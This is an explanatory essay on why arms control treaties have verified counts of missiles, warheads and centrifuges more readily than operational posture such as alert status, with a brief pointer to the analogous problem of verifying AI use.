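# Why arms control verifies weapon counts more readily than operational posture, and what that suggests for AI

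## What is operational posture, and how does it differ from a count of weapons?

Operational posture is how a state holds its weapons and plans to use them: how ready they are, where they are kept, what they would strike, and which rules and plans govern their launch. Arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons or military conduct, has mostly dealt with something simpler, the number and type of weapons on each side. From the 1970s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built an elaborate system for checking these numbers. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last of the treaties behind that system, New START, has expired with nothing to replace it.

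The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) let inspectors arrive at short notice, pick a deployed intercontinental missile at random and confirm that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the procedure. The inspections could not show whether the other side's leader would order a launch on the strength of a radar report, wait for the first explosion or never fire at all, because the same missile with the same warheads is compatible with all three policies.

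### Structural and operational arms control

*Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region* (Davis, 1988), a RAND study, distinguishes structural from operational arms control. Structural arms control limits the size and composition of forces. Operational arms control regulates what forces do and how ready they are, including how they train, where they deploy and where they keep their ammunition. A ceiling on launchers is structural, and so is a ban on a type of weapon, such as the 1987 ban on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A rule against large exercises near a border is operational. Davis was writing about NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks and divisions, not nuclear missiles, so some of his points apply to nuclear forces better than others.

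Davis admitted that the line between the two is blurred in places. A limit on the ratio of active to reserve units could count as either. Some analysts considered the removal of a division from Europe a reduction in forces, but Davis treated peacetime location as an operational matter because a division that has left can return fairly quickly.

Darilek and Setear (1990), in *Arms Control Constraints for Conventional Forces in Europe*, agreed with Davis and gave rough figures. A tank division that withdraws behind the Urals or across the Atlantic can return in several weeks, at a cost of a few million dollars. If the state scraps the tanks and sends the soldiers home, restoring the division takes many months and billions of dollars. They used such comparisons to build a "breakout spectrum", which ranks agreements by how long a state would need to restore its forces. Replacing destroyed weapons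 usually takes years. A state can undo most limits on deployment and training in days or months, and can immediately break a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Operational limits can still be numerical. Darilek and Setear broke every such limit into an object or activity, a quantity and a zone, and their examples include two field exercises a year and ten rounds of artillery ammunition leaving each depot per day. An observer can count exercises as well as missiles. Numerical treaties have also regulated posture to a small extent by counting deployed missiles separately from stored ones, since deployment is a rough indicator of readiness. Mayhew and colleagues explain that past treaties concentrated on deployed weapons because a state could not use stored ones in a surprise first strike.

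### Four layers of posture

Posture can be divided into four layers, from the hardware to the mind of the person in charge. An outsider could see much more of some layers than others.

| Layer | What it means for a nuclear force | Terms that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical readiness | Whether missiles, warheads and crews are in a state that allows prompt launch | Alert status, de-alerting, re-alerting |
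| Location and movement | Whether submarines are in port or at sea, and mobile launchers in garrison or dispersed | Deployment, dispersal |
| Standing orders and plans | Targets, strike options, and the rules on when to launch | Launch on warning |
| The leader's intention | What the person with authority to launch would decide | No first use |

Davis measured an army unit's readiness by how quickly it could fight effectively with the people and equipment it had. The best-prepared divisions needed hours, while the worst needed weeks or months. The nuclear counterpart is alert status, which is how quickly a crew can launch a weapon after receiving the order. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) estimated that the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom then had about 1,940 warheads ready for use on short notice, and that only the American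 and Russian forces could launch within minutes. The total is too old to describe today's forces, but it indicates the scale.

De-alerting lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon that stays in service, and re-alerting reverses this. For example, a missile's warheads could be removed and stored some distance away. De-alerting is therefore not disarmament, though the two can overlap. Kristensen and McKinzie classify reducing the number of warheads on each missile as partial de-alerting, and this also reduces the number of deployed warheads.

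Even technical readiness depends on more than hardware. Davis noted that the Soviet army trained on special training equipment and kept its war equipment separate. An inspector who established that a division's tanks had not moved for months would therefore have learned little about how well its soldiers were trained.

A force's location and movement often go together with its readiness, but not always. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that missile submarines can preserve a country's ability to retaliate without being on alert, as long as enough of them are at sea and safe from attack. They also point out that American and Russian plans already provided for dispersing forces, raising alert rates and loading more warheads in a crisis, and that an opponent would very probably take these moves for preparations to strike. START covered location and movement to a limited extent. According to the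 Congressional Research Service, each side had to notify the other when it moved treaty-limited items between declared facilities, and when its mobile missiles left for dispersal exercises.

Orders and plans exist on paper, in computer systems and in the drills of the people who would carry them out. Kristensen and McKinzie describe an American strategic war plan that included limited strike options, meant to stop a war from escalating after it had begun. Launch on warning also belongs in this layer. It means launching in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. It depends on technical readiness, since a missile that needs a day of preparation cannot leave its silo before an attack already in flight arrives. But high readiness doesn't show that a state would launch on warning, because a crew that can launch in minutes can also wait. Physical evidence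 may show that a state cannot do something, but it is much weaker evidence of what the state would choose to do when it can.

No first use, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, concerns the leader's intention. Darilek and Setear gave it a breakout time of essentially zero, because the president or the general secretary could change their mind at any time and the weapons would still be there. A declaration alone leaves no trace in the more physical layers of posture, but a government that took its pledge seriously might write it into its war plans, or arrange its forces so that striking first would be difficult. Someone might then look for evidence of the pledge in those layers.

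Hardware also influences decisions. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a group that included General James Cartwright, a former head of the American nuclear command who had defended the alert posture while in office. The group argued that missiles ready to launch at short notice and a command system built for speed "impose a severe constraint on presidential deliberation" in a crisis. If that is right, a leader's firm intention to wait may matter less than it seems to in peacetime.

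### Monitoring, verification and time to respond

Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering information relevant to an agreement, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether the other side is complying. The Congressional Research Service describes more steps. The treaty text sets out what each side may do, monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to a violation and how to respond. Problems can arise at any step. Even with a clear satellite photograph of a truck beside a silo, officials might disagree about whether the crew had come to repair the missile or to put its warheads back.

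Two kinds of monitoring recur throughout the history of arms control. The first, national technical means, consists of a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, which gather information without entering the other state's territory. The United States and Russia would run these with or without a treaty, because they also use them for ordinary intelligence. The agreements of the 1970s relied on national technical means and forbade each side to interfere with the other's, but did not define them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, remarked in 1985 that negotiators had defined obscure matters such as missile-defence radars in meticulous detail, and that neither side had pressed for a clear definition of this central term. The second kind, on-site inspection, happens only where an agreement provides for it. Inspectors from the other party or an international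 body visit a place to check a declaration against what is there.

No amount of monitoring removes all doubt, so governments have needed a standard for how much is enough. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response. The Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards were much the same in practice. Paul Nitze, who defended the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

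Both standards require timely detection, so the breakout spectrum matters. An inspection every few months gives ample warning if replacing a scrapped missile takes years. But if a crew can return a missile to alert in hours, the other side has to notice within hours and have a useful response it can carry out just as fast. At the far end of the spectrum, timely detection may be impossible. Darilek and Setear observed that nobody can fully confirm that a state has broken a promise to announce exercises until it holds an unannounced one, and by then the breakout has already happened. For a no-first-use pledge, the confirming event would be a nuclear explosion.

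That is a strong reason to expect posture to be hard to verify, but limits on posture may still be worth having. Davis argued that verifiability should be one criterion among several, and that a limit that is hard to verify should be compared with having no limit, which would openly permit the activity. He acknowledged that others saw a choice between familiar risks without an agreement and new, complicated risks with one. His argument seems most convincing where undetected cheating would gain little, and least convincing where a state had relaxed its own forces because it trusted the other side's word.

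### Rarely verified does not mean unverifiable

States have rarely verified one another's posture, but this does not show that they could not have. They may have tried and failed, judged the inspections too intrusive, or never seriously tried because they preferred to keep their options open. Each explanation would have different consequences for future agreements.

States have opened some military conduct to outside observation. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 required European states and the two superpowers to share information about their exercises and to admit observers to some of them. Numerical limits, meanwhile, are not always verifiable. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads to count. The Congressional Research Service points out that each government declared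 a figure that the other had no way to confirm. An explanation of why posture has been harder to verify has to account for cases like these as well as for silo inspections.

With artificial intelligence (AI), the corresponding contrast is between how many specialised computer chips a state has and which decisions it lets AI systems make. An inspector could in principle count the chips, but Daase and Kuhn write in *The Foundations of Arms Control* that autonomous functions in weapons are intangible and cannot be counted.

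## How did treaties verify warheads, launchers and centrifuges?

The first agreements on American and Soviet nuclear weapons did not include on-site inspections. Around 1960, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, the two governments discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own sensors. They used similar methods to verify the 1970s agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited launchers. A satellite could photograph a missile silo under construction, but its images could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside.

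### Witnessed destruction under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect the following June. It banned a whole class of missile, which was easier to check than a limit on the number of missiles would have been. After the deadline for destroying the missiles, inspectors did not need a total count, because even one remaining missile would be a violation.

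Verification began with each side listing its missiles, launchers, bases and support facilities, with the number of items at each place. Inspectors then toured the sites to confirm the figures. The Arms Control Association's *New START* describes the day of the first inspections, when an American team inspected a Soviet missile base while a Soviet team landed at Travis Air Force Base in California to visit sites there and in Arizona, Utah and Colorado. Ifft points out that it could be very difficult to establish later quantities of anything without an agreed baseline.

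Crews then destroyed the missiles at designated sites while inspectors from the other side watched. The crews blew up or burned the missile stages and cut up the launchers, and the Soviet Union disposed of some missiles by firing them. By the deadline in mid-1991, Soviet crews had destroyed 1,846 missiles and American crews 846. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system. The treaty did not require either government to dismantle any warheads. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, credit it with eliminating thousands of warheads, which is true only of warheads in service.

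For 13 years after the treaty took effect, each side could also inspect current and former missile sites at short notice. Each was allowed 20 visits a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185.

The SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted, caused the most trouble because its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was still assembling SS-25s, and a satellite could not tell which missile was inside a closed canister. The treaty therefore provided for portal monitoring, a permanent watch on a factory's exits. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20. From 1990 they X-rayed part of the missile inside its canister, and the Soviet side also had to open as many as eight canisters a year. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor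 plant at Magna, Utah.

Watching the factory did not show whether Soviet crews in the field had hidden an old SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Inspectors could check for this by measuring neutrons, which the plutonium in a warhead emits and some of which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their neutrons differed in intensity and pattern. In 1989 technicians from both countries measured the neutrons from each type of missile to obtain reference values. Inspectors at former SS-20 bases could then place a detector beside a closed canister and compare the reading with the reference. This let them identify the missile without looking at the warheads, whose design was secret.

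The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia maintained that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and nobody can tell a missile's range from its exterior. Mayhew and colleagues report that the treaty's joint commission did not resolve the parties' accusations against each other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. They conclude that states should raise such concerns early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

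### Counting what remained under START and New START

START and its successor, New START, let both sides keep large forces, so inspectors had to confirm totals. The treaties had different limits and counting rules.

| | START (in force 1994–2009) | New START (in force 2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | No equivalent limit | 800 |
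| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| How a missile counted | The number of warheads assigned to its type | The number of warheads actually on it |
| How a bomber counted | One, or a larger fixed number if equipped for long-range cruise missiles | One |
| Warheads in storage | No limit | No limit |

Verification again started from declarations. Under New START, the two governments exchanged full data on their forces every six months and notified each other of changes in between. By early 2014, according to Ifft, they had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a series of letters and numbers that inspectors could read and record. START had used these only for mobile intercontinental missiles, but they worked so well, Ifft writes, that New START extended them to all intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. If an inspector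 found a missile whose identifier belonged at another base or was missing from the data, the government that owned it had to explain the discrepancy.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were for bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair plants. A Type One inspection at a missile base included a warhead count.

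The team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base it wanted to see. From then on, the host could not move treaty-limited items out of that base. When the inspectors arrived, the host briefed them on how many missiles were there and how many warheads each carried. The inspectors chose one missile. The host's crew covered the cone-shaped re-entry vehicles that held its warheads, to hide their design, and then showed the inspectors the missile's front section. The covers had to leave each object distinguishable so that the inspectors could count the objects and compare the total with the briefing. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

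This worked because the host had to declare a number for every missile before learning which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose a state had put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, and inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so inspectors would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year and an 88 per cent chance within two. If the state had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, their chance in the first year would be below 10 per cent. Such sampling exposes large-scale cheating much more reliably than small-scale cheating, which fits the American standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

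Ifft wrote in 2014 that both sides were using their full quotas, and the final total supports this. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in March 2020, close to the 324 they would have made in nine years at the full quota of 36 a year.

American critics considered New START weaker than START. The Heritage Foundation, in *New START*, complained that the new treaty had dropped START's cooperative measures and its permanent monitoring of mobile missile production, and had greatly reduced data exchanges and notifications. Supporters replied that there was less to inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Verification of New START*, put the number of Russian facilities open to inspection at 35, compared with about 70 in Russia and other former Soviet states under START. It added that each Type One inspection gathered information that would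 have taken two inspections under START. The reply is convincing for bases, since 18 inspections a year is a high rate for 35 sites. It is less convincing for production, because Americans at Votkinsk had counted new missiles leaving the factory themselves, whereas under New START they depended on Russia to notify them before a missile left.

### Counting rules

Negotiators often replaced a fact that was hard to check with one that was easier. Bombers are the plainest example, because a bomber may carry many nuclear weapons or none, and crews can change the load. American bombers normally carry none, because the United States took them off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry, estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are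 available for the American bombers.

Because of this rule, the treaty's figures and independent estimates measured different things. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of 1,770 deployed American warheads and 1,718 Russian ones. Both are above the limit of 1,550, but they do not imply a violation because they include weapons kept at bomber bases.

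START had applied a similar rule to missiles. It assigned each type a fixed number of warheads, so every SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, counted as ten even if it carried fewer. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile did not carry more than its assigned number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but depended more on inspections.

The negotiators of the 1972 treaty on missile defences wanted to prevent either side from building radars that could guide interceptors across a whole country. A large radar's purpose is difficult to prove, so they regulated its position. As Podvig and Woolf explain, large early-warning radars had to stand on the periphery of the national territory and face outward, where they could not track missiles flying over the country. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar under construction near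 Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union argued that it was for tracking objects in space and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk, but it eventually admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf add that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. The violation therefore had little military importance, which is a common problem when inspectors check a substitute for what the treaty is meant to limit.

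No treaty has ever limited warheads in storage, as Ifft notes, and inspectors have not counted them. Under START and New START, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was *not* a nuclear warhead, and a low reading was enough. To count stored warheads, or to verify that a state had dismantled them, inspectors would have to confirm that an object *was* a warhead and not some other radioactive material in a warhead-shaped case. Researchers have developed one approach that tests for attributes all warheads share, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and another that compares the object with a template measured from a real warhead. Either could use an "information barrier", a device that analyses the radiation but shows only a green or red light, so that inspectors learn nothing about the design. Ifft considered the work promising but unfinished.

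The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads but did not limit stockpiles, so both could expand quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and could realistically add another 400 to 500 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

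### The end of New START and what has followed

Inspections never resumed after the pandemic. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, and in early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty ended.

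From then on, each side had to estimate the other's numbers from a distance. In its compliance report for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed near the warhead limit for much of that year and might at times have gone slightly over it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment came from national technical means. Satellites and other sensors were evidently good enough to rule out a large build-up, but not to determine whether Russia was slightly above or below 1,550 warheads, the kind of question that warhead inspections were meant to answer.

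In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension (Sasipornkarn 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The press reported at the time that overnight talks had been held on an informal arrangement, but six months later the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ described two countries living without arms control and an American government unwilling to hold talks in the current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

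On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) contains no limits on weapons and no provision for verification. Morić and Korda reported in late 2025 that the United States and Russia were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, even though the New START exchanges had ended.

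The Federation of American Scientists published Morić and Korda's study, a plan for this situation, and put the idea forward again when the treaty expired. Morić and Korda propose that the two countries keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and verify the numbers by satellite, with each side making its weapons easier for the other to observe, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". A state would open its silo doors as a satellite passed overhead to show whether there was a missile inside. It would paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers, and it might expose the re-entry vehicles on selected missiles so that the other side could count them by satellite. Alternatively, the countries could assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as START did.

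The plan has a precedent in the second SALT agreement, which the United States never ratified but both sides observed until 1986 without on-site inspections. Satellites have improved greatly since then, and Morić and Korda think a state could now hardly hide the construction of a large silo field. They accept that a satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, so a count from orbit would give only an upper limit. They also expect the plan to reveal changes in nuclear posture immediately. This seems too strong, because the measures they describe would mostly show the number and location of launchers and whether they are loaded, but not how soon a crew could fire. Each government would also have to open doors and expose missiles on request. This is less intrusive than admitting inspectors, but governments that have stopped exchanging even basic data may not agree to it.

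### Centrifuges under the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, applied similar methods to centrifuges. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that separates uranium-235, the isotope used in reactors and bombs, from the heavier and more common uranium-238. Thousands of linked centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations, and the same machines can go on to produce material for a bomb. Inspectors could not measure whether Iran intended to build a bomb, so the negotiators limited the things that determined how fast it could build one. They aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a single weapon.

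Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium for ten years with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, all at the Natanz plant. Another 1,044 could stay at the Fordow plant, inside a mountain, but could not be used with uranium. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Its concentration of uranium-235 could be at most 3.67 per cent, whereas weapons typically use about 90 per cent. These limits were mostly on equipment and material, though a clause known as Section T also prohibited certain research useful for designing a weapon.

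The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checked Iran's centrifuges. Its inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. Iran moved its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seals and cameras, and could take them out only to replace broken ones. Some of the seals were electronic and reported their status to the agency. The IAEA also monitored the manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts of a centrifuge to make, so that Iran could not easily build more centrifuges for a secret plant.

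An instrument on the pipes at Natanz measured enrichment continuously. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside the pipe could measure how much of it was passing. Pressure and temperature sensors showed the total amount of uranium gas in the pipe. The instrument calculated the concentration of uranium-235 from these two figures, so inspectors no longer had to wait for a laboratory to analyse samples.

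The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures and withheld the camera recordings, and in June 2022 it removed cameras. The IAEA could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but it could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. The UN restored its sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared the deal's restrictions over.

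Iran has not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites since. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA has since asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

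Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters, in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

### What made these objects countable

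Silos, submarines and bombers are large and cannot be built or replaced quickly, so an inspector's findings about them stay accurate for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need several years to put missiles back into 50 empty silos, and many months to load more warheads onto its submarines, because each submarine must return to port. It estimates that loading bombers would take only days or weeks. For bombers, New START's negotiators also gave up on counting the weapons each one actually carried and assigned each a fixed number instead.

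Declarations gave inspectors a list of sites, so they didn't have to search a whole country. A missile found anywhere else was a violation, whatever its owner intended. The method is much weaker against objects that a state never declares. Ifft recalls that a dissident group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment work, and that the world learned of illegal Soviet anthrax production through a leak that killed local people.

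Warheads and centrifuges are small enough to move by lorry, but inspectors could count warheads on missiles because the missiles were large and had known locations. For centrifuges, they depended on an unbroken record of seals, camera footage and component production. A gap in that record is hard to repair because someone may have moved centrifuges or canisters of uranium in the meantime, whereas inspectors can count silos again even after a year away.

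The parties also had to agree on what they were counting. START contained 124 definitions and New START 90. Ifft writes that even "missile" was harder to define than many had expected, because different types are kept in different states of assembly. The negotiators eventually sorted missiles into three classes, according to how crews maintained, stored and transported them, and wrote a separate definition for each.

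## Could anyone check that missiles had been taken off alert?

The treaties that counted missiles did not limit how quickly a crew could launch one. Washington and Moscow lowered their alert levels in the 1990s, but mostly through announcements and summit pledges that gave neither side a new right to inspect the other.

### What governments did, and what the other side could see

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles, which the United States was due to destroy under START, and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October that Soviet bombers would not stand on alert, their weapons would go into depots, and the navy would bring its own short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Kristensen and McKinzie stress that Bush avoided negotiations because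 he thought talks would only prolong the life of weapons he wanted to remove.

The bombers were the easiest part to observe. The United States had once kept about 30 per cent of its bombers beside runways, ready to take off before incoming missiles arrived, and a satellite photograph could show whether they were still there. Bailey and Barish accept that returning them to alert would also be highly visible in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1998), a critique of de-alerting from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Gorbachev may have given up less than Bush did, because Moscow had traditionally planned to put its bombers on alert only in a crisis (Karas, *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, 2001).

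The Minuteman II missiles came off alert in stages. Crews removed the panels that enabled a launch from the launch control centres, and over a few days they installed safety switches at the launch facilities. Later they took out the warheads and missiles, and by the end of 1997 they had destroyed the last silo. Satellites could observe the demolition, but not a missing panel or a new switch underground. At first, Moscow therefore had little evidence beyond Bush's word that the missiles were off alert.

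Outside observers could tell even less about the readiness of NATO's fighter-bombers in Europe. The alliance extended the time allowed to ready them for a nuclear mission from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. But at the bases that kept their nuclear role, the bombs stayed in vaults a few metres below the aircraft. Kristensen and McKinzie think other activity at the bases would probably reveal any attempt to re-alert the aircraft, although crews could load the bombs out of sight.

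In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Crews would instead aim missiles that were on alert at the open ocean, so that one launched by accident would land there. Britain, France and China made similar declarations. In 2000 all five governments declared that none of their nuclear weapons was aimed at any state, but they left this out of their joint statement in 2010.

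This "detargeting" changed only the coordinates in the missiles' guidance systems, which no outsider could read. A crew could restore the old targets within minutes. Bailey and Barish therefore called the agreement unverifiable. The American nuclear command had accepted detargeting partly because it changed little. Kristensen and McKinzie quote the command's assessment that the step was easy to reverse and had "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

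Clinton and Yeltsin came closer to a measure that inspectors could check at their Helsinki summit in March 1997. They were trying to rescue START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. They agreed to give Russia until the end of 2007 to destroy these missiles, provided both countries put the missiles due for elimination into "deactivated status" by the end of 2003. The Americans wanted to deactivate the missiles by removing their warheads, which START's inspectors could have confirmed. Some Russians preferred to modify parts of the missile. The parties abandoned START II after the United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002, so the Helsinki terms never took effect.

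Deactivating and de-alerting a missile can involve the same physical work. Karas distinguishes them by the owner's plans. A state deactivates missiles it intends to scrap and de-alerts missiles it might still need in a war. A government has little reason to care how long it would take to put the warhead back on a missile it is about to scrap, but both it and its opponent care a great deal if it still depends on the missile.

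### Karas's five criteria

Karas worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He finished the substance of his report in autumn 1998, and Sandia published it in April 2001. He took the dangers of high alert seriously but did not assume that every de-alerting measure would reduce them, so he assessed the main proposals against five criteria.

A measure should have *visibility*, meaning that the other side can confirm that the force can no longer attack without warning. Its *expense* should not discourage either government, and Russia had very little money at the time. It should preserve the *survivability balance*, so that de-alerting does not leave one side's weapons dangerously easy to destroy. It should have *timing equivalence*, meaning that both sides need about the same time to re-alert, since otherwise the faster one might be able to strike before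 the slower one was ready. It should also help the START reductions, or at least not delay them. Karas added that warheads removed from missiles should not become easier to steal.

He recognised that people would weigh these criteria differently. Someone who believes that a few hundred surviving warheads will deter any attack can tolerate some undetected cheating, because an opponent who secretly re-alerted even some hundreds of weapons would still face devastating retaliation. The same cheating could be dangerous in the view of someone who thinks deterrence requires much larger forces, ready for use. How well a de-alerting agreement must be verified therefore depends partly on a judgement about deterrence that inspections cannot settle.

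The table summarises seven measures. It mostly follows Karas, with one objection from Bailey and Barish.

| Measure | Delay it adds | How the other side could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Hours to days for one missile; weeks to months for tens or hundreds | Random warhead inspections, silo-door sensors, satellites | Hidden spare warheads reloaded between inspections; mobile missiles are hard to monitor |
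| Disable power or guidance components | Hours, or days at most | Random inspections, silo-door sensors | A backup component that inspectors do not know about |
| Block silo doors | Hours per silo, if the blockage is sound | Random inspections of the door mechanism, silo-door sensors | Fake rubble; according to Bailey and Barish, explosives could clear the doors quickly |
| Disable mobile launchers | Hours | Frequent inspections at bases, spot checks in the field | Crews could reverse the change between visits; dispersed launchers are harder to check |
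| Remove warheads from submarines in port | No estimate; longer for Russia, with more missiles to reload | Random inspections, or satellite images of open missile tubes | Hidden spare warheads, as on land |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | Probably hours | No plausible method | There is nothing to observe |
| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | A submarine chosen by the other side reveals its position | A signal sent from a different submarine; a wrong estimate of the submarine's speed |

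### What inspectors could and could not confirm

Inspectors can readily see whether warheads have been removed from missiles in silos. START's inspectors could have used the warhead counts they already conducted to confirm that a missile carried none. The number of visits needed would depend on how quickly the other side could gain from cheating. Karas thought that a quota close to START's might be enough to check compliance from year to year. Inspectors would need to visit much more often if a state could reload one or more missiles a day and gain an advantage within weeks.

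Karas therefore suggested remote sensors on the silo doors. A crew cannot put a warhead back without opening the door, so the sensors would quickly reveal large-scale reloading. He thought they might replace most of the inspections.

Bruce Blair, a former researcher at the Brookings Institution and the best-known advocate of de-alerting, wanted inspectors to monitor the removed warheads as well. Karas saw little advantage in this. Inspectors would need an unbroken record of each warhead's journey from missile to depot, and they would still have to check the missiles because the owner might have spare warheads elsewhere. If they checked only the missiles, they would not have to prove that an object in storage was a real warhead.

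Bailey and Barish were far less optimistic. They wrote that inspectors would need continuous, intrusive monitoring to be sure that nobody had secretly replaced a warhead, and that even then a state might cheat. This is probably true of a single warhead, but a handful of reloaded missiles would hardly be a militarily significant violation when both countries had thousands of warheads. Karas's case seems stronger for silo-based missiles.

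The same measure did worse on his other criteria. If both countries removed the warheads from their land-based missiles, American submarines could still destroy Russian silos, and Russia could no longer launch its missiles before they were hit. Warheads in a few known depots would also be a tempting target. Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst, objected to the cost. He estimated that each missile division would have to store 180 to 200 warheads in a facility costing several million dollars, and that every missile would need an electronic simulator in place of its warhead. Karas was not persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to deactivate most of these missiles under START II.

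Disabling a component would be cheaper than moving the warheads from their silos to a vulnerable depot. An inspector could confirm that a part was missing or switched off, but to be confident that nothing else could do the same job, the inspector would need detailed knowledge of the missile's design, which neither government was likely to share.

One proposal for blocking silo doors was to pile rocks on top of them. Inspectors would have had to check that the rocks were real and that the doors could not push them aside. Crews would also have had to clear the rocks for maintenance, a particular burden for Russia, whose large liquid-fuelled missiles were already past their intended service life.

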